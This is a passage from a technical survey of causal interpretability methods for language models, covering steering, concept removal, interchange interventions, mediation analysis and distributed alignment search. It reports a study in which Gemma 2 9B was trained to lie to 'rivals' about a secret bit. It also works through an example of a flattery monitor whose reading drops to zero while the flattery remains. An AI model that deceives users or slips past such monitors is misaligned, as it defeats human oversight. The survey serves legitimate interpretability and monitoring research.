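*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studied that situation. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched dialogues. In the neutral version, the user gave no demographic hints. In the others, each of the user's five messages contained a cue for one of nine groups: Black, Asian, White, male or female users, or children, adolescents, adults or older adults. The cues included Kwanzaa celebrations, playground games and slang such as "no cap", but never named the group. The assistant's turns covered the same topics in every version, and every dialogue ended with a request for five films.

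The researchers measured the change in the recommendations in two ways. One was the distance between the plot descriptions of the two lists, computed with a text-embedding model. The other was the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the group in question. On a sample of films, a human annotator agreed with 93% of GPT-4o's labels for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

Across five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the cues significantly changed the recommendations in 31 of 45 combinations of model and group. Cues for Black users and for children had a significant effect in all five models, while cues for White users had no significant effect in any of them.

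To locate the layers involved, Yan and colleagues ran each model on the neutral dialogue but replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the one from the cued dialogue. They then scored how close this brought the next-token distribution to the cued one:

score = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. A score of 1 means that replacing the activation fully reproduces the cued prediction, though only for the first token of the reply.

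One measure of a cue's effect on the activations is the length of the difference between the cued and neutral activations at the ten highest-scoring layers, divided by the length of the activation for the film request alone. For Asian cues in Llama 3 8B, this measure correlated at 0.87 with the distance between the two film lists. For Black cues, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across models. For White cues, which didn't change the recommendations, they never exceeded 0.34.

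These correlations don't show that the activations represent race or age. They use only the length of the difference in activations and ignore its direction, and any edit that changes a dialogue more would tend to change both the activations and the answer more.

The removal experiments used three of the models, and dialogues with cues for two attributes at once, such as race and gender. For each attribute, the researchers averaged the differences between cued and neutral activations, took out the part shared with the other attribute, and scaled the result to length 1. They applied the resulting direction v at two to six layers:

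h′ = h − α(v·h)v

With α = 1, this is exact removal. With α = 5, a reading of 3 becomes −12, which pushes the activation strongly in the opposite direction. An effect that appears only when α is above 1 is therefore a steering result, not evidence that the ordinary output depends on the property.

Three models, three pairs of attributes and two possible targets give 18 settings. For each setting, Yan and colleagues reported the strength that worked best. The share of films associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven of them, always at strengths from 2 to 5. The changes, in percentage points, were:

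| Model | Cues in the dialogue | Removed | Best strength | Change at best strength | Change at exact removal | Change with "ignore demographics" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Race, gender | Race | 2 | −3.0 | −1.7 | +2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Race, gender | Gender | 5 | −16.9 | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender, age | Gender | 5 | −3.9 | −0.5 | +5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender, age | Age | 5 | −2.4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
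| Qwen3 8B | Race, gender | Race | 5 | −9.2 | −1.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Race, age | Race | 4 | −13.0 | −5.9 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gender, age | Gender | 5 | −3.0 | +1.8 | +0.7 |

The largest effect, in Mistral, almost disappears with exact removal. Exact removal causes a significant fall in only three of the 18 settings (race in both Qwen settings and age in Mistral). The clearest is a fall of 5.9 points in Qwen, or about three of the 50 films in ten lists of five. Choosing the best removal strength on the same data used to measure the effect also exaggerates the larger figures.

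In three of the seven settings (the first three rows of the table), removing one attribute didn't change the films associated with the other. But in Qwen, removing race from dialogues with race and age cues also reduced age-related films by 10.4 points.

A random direction of the same length is a weak control because an activation usually has only a small component along it, so the formula removes very little. Yan and colleagues therefore ran a second control in which the random change was as large as the real one at every token. At exact removal, the random change slightly increased race-related films in both Qwen settings, while the real one reduced them. This is the study's best evidence that a model's recommendations depend on the removed direction. At strength 5, the random change also altered the plots of the recommended films, so some of the effect on plot distance at that strength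 comes from disturbing the activations in general.

The paper's conclusion that removal often works better than telling the model to ignore demographics holds for Qwen but not for Llama. In Llama, the instruction reduced films associated with gender or age by 5 to 8 points in all four settings, while removal reduced them in none. Removal had small side effects. Accuracy on 500 general-knowledge and reasoning questions fell by at most 0.6 points at exact removal and 2.8 points at strength 5.

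Another result from the study may explain why exact removal had so little effect. The activation difference for a dialogue with two cues was roughly a weighted sum of the differences for each cue alone, provided these came from the same scenario. When they came from another scenario, the average fit fell from 0.65 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of a cue's effect on the activations therefore seems to be specific to the dialogue, and removing an averaged direction takes out only the part that dialogues share.

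Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the topic of a cue from its demographic content. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families because the model has inferred the user's race, or because the conversation was about Kwanzaa. A user who asks about Kwanzaa for a school assignment would provide a useful comparison. The researchers also didn't test whether a probe could still read the attribute after the removal.

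### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose two standards for such a test. An intervention is complete if it fully changes or removes the intended property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. To measure both, they train separate "validation" probes on texts that the intervention's own probes never saw. They choose these texts so that the intended property is independent of the other property being measured.

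If a removal is complete, the validation probe should give each of the property's k values the same probability. With TV for total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions,

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)]·TV(probe's output, equal probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − TV(other probe's output after, before) / largest possible TV

Suppose the probe for party still gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 after a removal. The distance from equal probabilities is 0.2, so completeness is 1 − 2·0.2 = 0.6. If a probe for topic moves from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.89. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which the paper calls reliability, is 0.72.

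They tested BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys [locks] the door", where the number of "boy" determines the verb and the number of "keys" should not matter. At the last layer, INLP had selectivity of 0.78 but completeness of only 0.33. AlterRep, which uses the same probes to shift the activation toward the property's opposite value instead of removing the property, had selectivity of 0.72 and completeness of 1.00.

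INLP's low score may be partly due to the test. Every English sentence of this kind has a singular or plural subject, so the validation probe was never trained on activations that lack grammatical number, and its output for them is hard to interpret. But the model's later layers also receive these unfamiliar activations, which is a problem for removal in general. The problem may be milder for political party, since many real tweets give no hint of it.

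*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since used these measures to compare AlterRep with three other methods on Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M.

### When two properties go together

Completeness and selectivity conflict when properties are correlated. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a language in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Even if researchers remove exactly the direction that represents number, they can still infer number from the choice of verb. To make number impossible to predict from the activations, they would have to erase the verb too.

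They therefore split each activation into the part inside the removed subspace and the part outside it, then recombine parts from different texts at random. This breaks the correlation between them. They measure how much information each part carries about the model's own next word, so they don't need a separate probe. An ideal subspace meets four conditions:

- **Erasure:** the outside part carries no information about the property.
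- **Encapsulation:** the inside part carries all of it.
- **Containment:** the inside part carries no other information about the next word.
- **Stability:** the outside part keeps all the other information.

LEACE averaged 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability, where 1 is ideal, in tests on GPT-2 models and Llama 2 with properties such as grammatical number and the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Its guarantee about linear classifiers therefore doesn't mean that it has isolated the property as the model uses it. These measures need lists of next words that express each value of the property, such as "walk" and "walks", so they would be difficult to apply to an author's party.

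### How removal can mislead, and how to check

If the activations hold redundant copies of a property, removing one copy may not change the output even when the model depends on that property. To look for other copies, a researcher can train new probes at other tokens and in the remaining dimensions, then repeat the removal wherever those probes detect the property.

Later layers can also restore a property after its removal. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Removal in the second half of the network lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points. Probing every layer after the intervention reveals such recovery. To prevent it, *LEACE* removes the property from every layer in order, fitting each removal to activations that the earlier removals have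 already changed. Removals fitted separately on the unmodified model may fail when applied together, because each one changes the activations that the next receives.

A method that only equalizes averages leaves non-linear traces of the property in the activations. Suppose a number x in the activations is 1 or −1, equally often, for women and always 0 for men. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) separates the groups perfectly. Training a small neural network on the activations after removal can reveal such traces, but it can't show whether the model uses them.

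General damage to the model has the opposite effect, making it seem to depend on a property when it doesn't. Comparing against random directions and measuring side effects help detect this damage, as they do for steering. Damage is an unlikely explanation if removing gender makes advice to men and women more alike without changing its quality, but it is the likelier explanation if the advice becomes worse for everyone.

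### Removal as a test for safety probes

The same test matters for probes that developers use to monitor a model for unwanted behaviour, such as flattery. Removing the probe's direction may not reduce flattery, even if the probe is accurate and adding the direction increases flattery.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, flattery and informality, and the flattering replies in the training data were also much more informal, so the mean difference is (1, 4). Projecting out this direction turns a flattering but formal activation of (1, 0) into about (0.94, −0.24). Almost all of the flattery remains, but the monitor's reading is zero. Fitting the direction on flattering and non-flattering replies that are equally informal would avoid this.

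The developer should also compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the removal, and report the uncertainty in the difference. If flattery falls from 20% to 16% of replies, with 500 replies in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −1 to 9 percentage points. Because this interval includes zero, the developer can't conclude that the removal had any effect.

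## Exchanging the property between matched texts

Pushing activations can move them to values that no text produces, and removing a property from them can damage them. An interchange intervention reduces both problems by taking the new value from a second text. The researcher runs the model on two matched texts that differ in the property, then replaces the property's value in one text's activations with its value from the other and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

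The exchange also measures what share of the text's total effect on the output passes through the representation. Steering and removal don't measure this share, so the exchange comes closest to testing whether a property that a probe can detect also shapes what the model generates.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose that text 1 seems to come from a Democrat and text 2 from a Republican, and that both end with the same unfinished sentence. The program first runs the model on text 2 and stores the activation h₂ at the chosen layer and token. It then runs the model on text 1 up to that layer, where the activation is h₁, and replaces only the component along the party direction w, which has length 1:

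h′ = h₁ + (w·h₂ − w·h₁)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8), h₁ = (1, 2) and h₂ = (5, 3), the two readings are 2.2 and 5.4. The exchange adds 3.2 times w to h₁, which gives h′ = (2.92, 4.56). The reading of h′ is 5.4, the same as for text 2, and its component perpendicular to w is the same as for text 1. For a subspace of several perpendicular directions, the program replaces the component along each. The later layers compute from h′, and the model samples a continuation. The researcher repeats this many times and compares the results with continuations of the two unaltered texts.

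The texts determine the size of the change, so the researcher doesn't need to choose a strength but must still choose which tokens to change. Two texts rarely have the same number of tokens, so it is simplest to make the exchange at tokens they share, such as those of the unfinished sentence. But the model can still attend to the original cues earlier in text 1, so the experiment may underestimate the role of the representation. Once the model starts writing, the continuations differ and there is no matching token to take a value from. One option is to hold the reading at text 2's last value.

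Two further exchanges help interpret the results. Replacing the whole activation shows how much of the text's effect is available at that layer and token. Exchanging the party component between two texts by authors of the same party should change little. Any large change would have to come from something else that varies along w.

The choice of direction matters as much as it does for steering. In the earlier worked example, the class averages differed by Δ = (1, 0), the best probe pointed along (1, −0.8), and the later layers used the sum of the two numbers. Exchanging the component along the probe's direction changes that sum by only 0.12 on average, while changing the text changes it by 1. The experiment would attribute 12% of the effect to the representation, although all of it passes through these two numbers. An alternative is to measure the difference with the probe and add it along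 the mean difference, as LEACE does when it removes a property:

h′ = h₁ + [w·(h₂ − h₁)]Δ, with w scaled so that w·Δ = 1

In the example, this changes the sum by the full 1. It also carries over anything else the mean difference contains, such as topic.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose that the output of interest has probability 0.20 after text 1 and 0.60 after text 2. With the representation exchanged in each direction, there are four conditions:

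| | Representation from text 1 | Representation from text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Text 2 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The effects are differences from the top left cell:

total effect = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

indirect effect = 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24

direct effect = 0.38 − 0.20 = 0.18

Changing only the representation measures the indirect effect, and changing the text while holding the representation at its old value measures the direct effect. The direct effect bypasses only this representation, so it may still pass through a second copy of the property elsewhere in the model.

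The two parts add up to 0.42, which is 0.02 more than the total. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = 0.40 − 0.24 − 0.18 = −0.02

The interaction is negative because the representation matters slightly less in text 2 than in text 1. Exchanging it changes the probability by 0.24 in text 1, but by only 0.60 − 0.38 = 0.22 in text 2. The representation therefore carries 60% of the total effect by the first measure and 55% by the second, and a careful report gives both. Redundant copies tend to make the interaction negative, because either copy alone can produce much of the effect, while the interaction is positive if the model needs two components together.

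The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the total effect is 1.79 and the interaction is −0.25, or 14% of the total instead of 5%. The interaction is hard to estimate because it combines four sampled rates. With 1,000 samples per condition, the standard error is about 0.03 for the interaction and 0.02 for the indirect effect. The indirect effect of 0.24 would be clear, but the interaction of −0.02 could easily be chance.

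### Causal mediation in GPT-2

These definitions come from the study of cause and effect in fields such as medicine. A drug may cure a disease directly but also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too, which makes the aspirin a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models, with neurons and attention heads (parallel units that fetch information from earlier tokens) as mediators. Researchers can run a model on the same text under any condition, whereas they usually can't observe the same patient with and without the drug.

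After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text but gave the neuron the value it has for "man".

In the smallest standard GPT-2, exchanging about 4% of the neurons reproduced the average total effect of 112, but the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0. An experimenter who exchanged one neuron at a time could conclude that none mattered much. Part of this gap may come from the choice of scale, since effects on a ratio multiply. If ten components each double the ratio, each has a separate effect of 1, and these add up to 10. Together, the components multiply the ratio by 1,024, which is an effect of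 1,023.

For attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and exchanged the heads' attention weights. Exchanging ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of exchanging all of them. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total, which is guaranteed only when there is no interaction. This is less surprising here than in the neuron experiment, because the total effect was only 0.25 and small effects tend to add up even in a nonlinear system. The 0.25 excludes sentences with negative or very small effects, and the total effect was 0.12 with all sentences included.

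The neuron results are limited evidence about implicit properties, because the word "man" states a gender and the largest effects occurred in the word vectors and the first layer. Replacing the word vector for "nurse" with the one for "man" amounts to editing the text. An exchange is more informative when the texts never state the property and the exchange is made in later layers, where the model may have inferred something from the words. Yan and colleagues met both conditions when they exchanged whole activations to locate the effect of demographic cues, but their exchange didn't isolate the demographic part of those activations.

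### Flipping the truth of a statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an exchange to find where a model stores whether a statement is true, and then tried to flip that property there. The false prompt gave two labelled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The matched prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true. For each token and layer, they copied the residual-stream vector from the true prompt into the false one, one vector at a time, and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".

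In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of vectors mattered. The first, at the city's name, probably encoded the city. The last, at the end of the prompt, already encoded the answer. The middle group, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, probably summarized the statement, since a full stop has no truth value of its own. Tigges and colleagues found that commas played a similar role for sentiment.

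For the second experiment, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to the middle group and added the probes' directions there while the model judged statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'." Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Their normalized indirect effect for false statements is

(D for false statements after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

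If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones, and 0.3 for false ones after the push, the result is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A value of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as it accepts true ones. For false statements, the results were:

| Training texts | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
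| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negated statements | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Comparisons of numbers | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text, not factual | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

None of these training sets contained Spanish words, so the high values are good evidence of a direction that works across topics. In the last row, however, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text flipped the 70B model's judgments almost as well as the best truth direction did, even though a direction that separates such text was a poor detector of truth in general. Truth and likelihood were closely correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), so the model may have been judging plausibility.

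Despite its name, this measure is best read as the result of a steering experiment, expressed as a share of the total effect. Instead of exchanging values between texts, Marks and Tegmark added each direction, scaled so that adding it moves the average false statement to the probe's reading for the average true one. An exchange along that direction does the same on average. But they added it at several layers, so the readings could end up well beyond those of real true statements, whereas repeated exchanges would set the same value each time. The scaling also makes the added vector shorter for logistic regression than for the mean difference whenever the two directions differ, which may partly explain why logistic regression does worse in the table.

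### Making the second value without a second text

When no matched text exists, the researcher has to construct the property's other value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called AlterRep, using sentences such as "The skater the officers love [is/are] happy", where BERT has to fill in the verb. If BERT represents the verb as part of the clause about the officers, it should predict "are".

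They trained eight probes in sequence to tell whether a word is inside such a clause. AlterRep then gives each probe's reading r the desired sign and multiplies its size by a strength α:

new reading = α·|r| for "inside", −α·|r| for "outside"

With the paper's setting of α = 4, the edit changes a reading of −2 for a verb outside the clause to 8. Flipping the sign alone would give 2, so the edit also pushes the reading much further in the new direction. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

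Making the verb look as if it were inside the clause increased the probability of the wrong form by up to 14 points, from a baseline of 8%. The opposite edit reduced errors by at most 2 points overall, but by up to 16 points in sentences that BERT originally got wrong. Neither edit made a significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no such clause. This selectivity is the strongest part of the evidence, since general damage would have affected those sentences too. Editing random subspaces produced only small changes that didn't fit the predictions.

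The effects appeared only in layers five to eight of twelve, although probes were accurate in every layer. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the information only in those layers. The verb may already be determined by the last layers, so changing the clause information there would not affect it. A probe can therefore detect a property at a layer where it no longer affects the output, even if it did at an earlier layer.

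A newer method derives the direction from the model's output. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* proposes moving the last layer's activation along the gradient of the difference between two words' logits. At that layer, the gradient is simply

g = u(are) − u(is)

where u(i) is the vector by which the model multiplies the activation to get the logit of word i. No push of the same length widens the gap between the two logits more. The method needs no probe, and it can use several words for each value of the property by adding up their vectors.

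The evaluation uses the completeness and selectivity scores of Canby and colleagues. For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3 8B, the method scored 0.94 for completeness and 0.81 for selectivity, compared with 0.95 and 0.65 for AlterRep. It was more reliable on most of the other grammatical tests.

These scores show that the method is good at changing a chosen property, but it is a poor test of whether the model uses that property. A direction defined as the best way to turn "is" into "are" will do so in any model, and the same method would also turn "is" into an unrelated word. It is more informative that a separate probe for grammatical number also changed its reading, because this links the property to the output. An author's party has no pair of words that defines its two values, and a direction built from a list of partisan words might change only those words.

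Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate a model's later layers by a linear map and invert it to find how to change an earlier layer's representation to get a different output. For example, they find what to add to the representation of Miles Davis so that the model outputs that he plays the guitar. The approximation reproduced the model's answers for most subjects in only 48% of the 47 relations studied. Where the approximation fails, we can't expect the inverted map to give the right change.

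### Learning the subspace from the exchange itself

If neither the probe's direction nor the mean difference is the right one to exchange, a researcher can search for a better one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with an arbitrary direction or subspace, exchanges it between many pairs of texts, and measures the gap between the model's output and the output expected if the property had changed. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace to reduce this gap, while the model stays fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the exchange produces the predicted output.

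Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied DAS to sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 correctly continues with "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Earlier work had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second and avoids the name in that position. The matched text has the names in the other order.

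Changing the order has almost no total effect on which name the model predicts, because "Mary" is right in both texts. But if only the position signal changes, it points to the wrong name and the model tends to output "John". The two routes cancel out, so a researcher who measured only the total effect would miss a representation that strongly affects the output.

DAS found a direction in the residual stream after the ninth of GPT-2's twelve layers, and exchanging it flipped the answer in 74.8% of cases. DAS also found a direction inside that layer's feed-forward network, even though the network's whole activation seemed not to affect the answer. The disagreement is about how to interpret this second direction.

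### The dormant path

Makelov and colleagues argue that an exchange can produce the expected output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three inner numbers, and its output is twice the second plus the third:

inner numbers = (x, 0, x); output = 2·0 + x = x

The first number is readable but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third transmits the input to the output. If we exchange the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a mixture of the first two, between inputs 1 and 5, the inner numbers for input 1 change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, even though the third number hasn't changed. The difference in the first number determined the size of the change, which affected the output through the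 second number.

A feed-forward network has plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2, it turns 3,072 inner values into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the inner dimensions have no effect on the output. To test whether the learned direction depended on these dimensions, Makelov and colleagues split it into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. In the residual stream, the later layers together use every dimension, so they based the split on the three attention heads that matter most for this task.

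| What they exchanged | Feed-forward network: fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped | Residual stream: fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part later steps read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part they ignore | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

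The preference is the difference between the two names' logits. A fall of 100% makes the logits equal, and a larger fall makes the wrong name more likely. In the feed-forward network, removing the ignored part eliminated most of the effect, although that part had no effect alone. In the residual stream, removing it made little difference. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward network's weights with random ones, which probably could not represent the position of a name, and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

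Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how a network spreads information over its activations. They argue that real texts vary along directions that later steps ignore, and that there is no reason for a genuine representation to exclude those directions.

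They support this by applying the test to the third number in the small network, which both sides agree carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, exchanging it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. But an exchange sets the reading to the other text's value only if the direction has length 1, and this vector has length 0.45. Scaled to length 1, it gives exactly 5. The mixture of the first two numbers also passes the test, because the part of it that the output reads points the same way. So this network is too simple for the test to separate the two directions, and it can't show that the test fails in GPT-2.

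Another objection is that the effect in the feed-forward network is tiny. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found that exchanging the direction there flipped about 4% of answers, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a correct null result from DAS. They also point out that the preference, measured in log-odds, can halve without changing the answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

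For sampled text, however, the log-odds matter more than the flips. GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in the log-odds reduces this to about 6.5 to 1, which raises the wrong name's share of the two names' combined probability from about 3% to 13%. Almost none of this change would be visible under greedy decoding.

Wu and colleagues are more convincing about another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may encode only "answer Rome". The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, places and templates.

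The best evidence in this dispute comes from exchanging the whole activation. Replacing the feed-forward network's whole activation with the one from the other text slightly strengthened the right answer, so the network doesn't normally carry the position signal to the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that it could contain two signals that cancel, but they think it implausible that so many such layers would. Whatever the effect is called, if exchanging one part of an activation does far more than exchanging the whole, that is weak evidence that the part carries the text's own effect. The residual stream has this problem to some extent, since exchanging the learned direction there flipped more answers than exchanging the whole activation did. DAS looks for the direction with the largest effect, so it can find one whose effect when exchanged is larger than its normal contribution.

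A party probe in the residual stream is safer than a learned direction in a feed-forward network, because what later layers compute at a token depends only on the residual stream at that token and on earlier tokens. But the probe's direction can mix a component that the model doesn't use with one that rarely varies in real text. Splitting the direction and exchanging the parts separately is worthwhile, even if the split is only approximate.

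### Combinations that no text produces

An exchange takes each value from a real text, but it can produce a combination that no real text would. In the small network, every input gives activations of the form (x, 0, x), but the exchange produced (3, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues saw the same thing in GPT-2. The feed-forward network's output differed only slightly between the two orders of names before the exchange, but differed strongly and in the opposite direction afterward.

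The problem can arise even when each number stays within its normal range. Suppose two numbers each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so that they usually rise and fall together. Text 1 gives (−1, −1) and text 2 gives (1, 1). Exchanging only the first number gives (1, −1). The squared distance from the average, adjusted for the covariance Σ, is

d² = hᵀΣ⁻¹h = (h₁² + h₂² − 1.6·h₁h₂)/0.36

where h₁ and h₂ are now the two numbers in h. Each original text has a d² of 1.1, which is quite ordinary, but the exchanged activation has a d² of 10. If the numbers are Gaussian, fewer than 1% of texts are that far out. A later layer may respond to the mismatch itself, for instance by becoming less certain.

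Exchanging an implicit property is especially likely to produce activations unlike those from real text, because many other features of a text vary with the property. Exchanging only the party component, for example, may combine a Republican component with a text full of Democratic vocabulary. Some real texts have this combination, and the researcher can check whether the exchanged activations resemble theirs. The researcher can also compare d² after exchanges between parties with d² after exchanges within a party. If d² is much larger for exchanges between parties, the output may be reacting to unusual activations. Using closely matched texts helps because the exchange changes less, but it also leaves less of the property's ordinary effect to measure.

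### The cost of assuming the wrong author

All of these experiments need a measure of the output, such as the probability of one word. An author's party or age may instead make small differences to thousands of words. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, proposes a measure that covers all of them. The researcher makes the model assume that author X wrote a text that is really by author Y, and measures how much worse it predicts the text. ("Truesight" is the essay's term for a model's ability to infer facts about an author.)

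To represent an author, the essay suggests running many of the author's texts through a sparse autoencoder and keeping the features that stay active whatever the topic. Fixing those features while the model reads someone else's text is a kind of exchange. The cost per token, in bits, is

(1/n) Σₜ log₂ [P(tokenₜ | context) / P_X(tokenₜ | context)]

where P is the model's normal prediction, P_X its prediction when it has to assume author X, and n the number of tokens.

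In the earlier example with two authors, a word had probability 0.10 in B's writing. A model that was 90% sure of B gave it 0.092, and one that was 90% sure of A gave it 0.028. If B is the real author, the wrong assumption costs

0.10·log₂(0.092/0.028) + 0.90·log₂(0.908/0.972) ≈ 0.08 bits

each time this word is a possibility. The essay gives 0.01 bits per character as an illustration of what author inferences might be worth on social media, not as a measurement. At that rate, assuming the wrong author would cost 2.8 bits over a tweet of 280 characters, which makes the tweet about seven times less probable.

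The essay also suggests giving the model some facts about the real author, such as age, sex and location, and measuring how much of the loss this reverses. That would show how much of what the model infers is explained by a few familiar attributes. Gwern expects them to explain most of it, and tens of thousands of subtler attributes to explain the rest.

Fixing any features, even ones unrelated to the author, will probably make predictions worse. A sensible control is to fix Y's own features, computed from other texts by Y, and subtract the resulting increase in prediction error. To isolate the effect of party, one could compare the increase in error when using the features of another author from the same party with the increase when using those of an author from the other party, matched for topic and age. The researcher would also have to keep the features fixed at every token, since evidence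 about the real author appears throughout the text.

On human-written text, the measure shows how much the model's inference about the author helps it predict the text, so it depends on whether that inference was correct. If the model had represented a Democrat as a Republican, switching the representation to Democrat would improve its predictions and make the measure negative, even though the model clearly used the representation. Scoring text sampled from the model instead shows how much the inference changes what the model writes. The expected value of the measure is then the KL divergence between the model's normal and altered predictions, which can't be negative.

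## Reading a null result

A probe may predict a property almost perfectly while steering, removal and exchange all leave the output unchanged. Either the model doesn't use the property, or it does and the experiment failed to detect it.

A model can encode information that it doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe on the networks' sentence vectors still told past from present tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It did about equally well on networks trained on both tenses.

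Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In networks that started from random word vectors, accuracy was only 60% to 63%. The case is less clear for a large language model, because it learns to predict all kinds of text and few properties are as useless to it as tense was to these networks. A researcher therefore has to rule out the ways an experiment can fail before concluding that the model doesn't use a property.

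### Floors and ceilings

An intervention can affect a model and still barely change the probability of an answer if that probability starts near 0 or 1. Suppose the intervention adds 1 to the answer's log-odds. A probability of 50% rises to 73%, but a probability of 0.1% rises only to 0.27%, which few experiments would detect. Measuring log-odds avoids this problem, and so does choosing prompts for which the answer's probability starts near 50%.

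*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a null result partly of this kind. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and the trained model lied to rivals on every trial. A linear probe fitted on both ally and rival trials classified the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding the probe's direction at layer 32 of 42 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation.

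The share of truthful answers was zero before the push, so the experiment could detect only an increase. It could also miss a large increase in the probability of a truthful answer, as with greedy decoding, because Jayabahu counted only which of two permitted letters was more likely.

In a second version, the share of truthful answers had more room to change. Jayabahu instructed the original model to lie to rivals, and about 21% of its answers to them were truthful. Pushing the activations by up to about 9% of their typical length left this share between 21% and 23%.

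### How small an effect the test could detect

Even zero changes in 1,000 trials doesn't prove that there is no effect. If an intervention changes each answer with probability p, the chance of seeing no changes in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The intervention therefore changes at most about 0.3% of answers. If none of n trials shows a change, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so ruling out an effect of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

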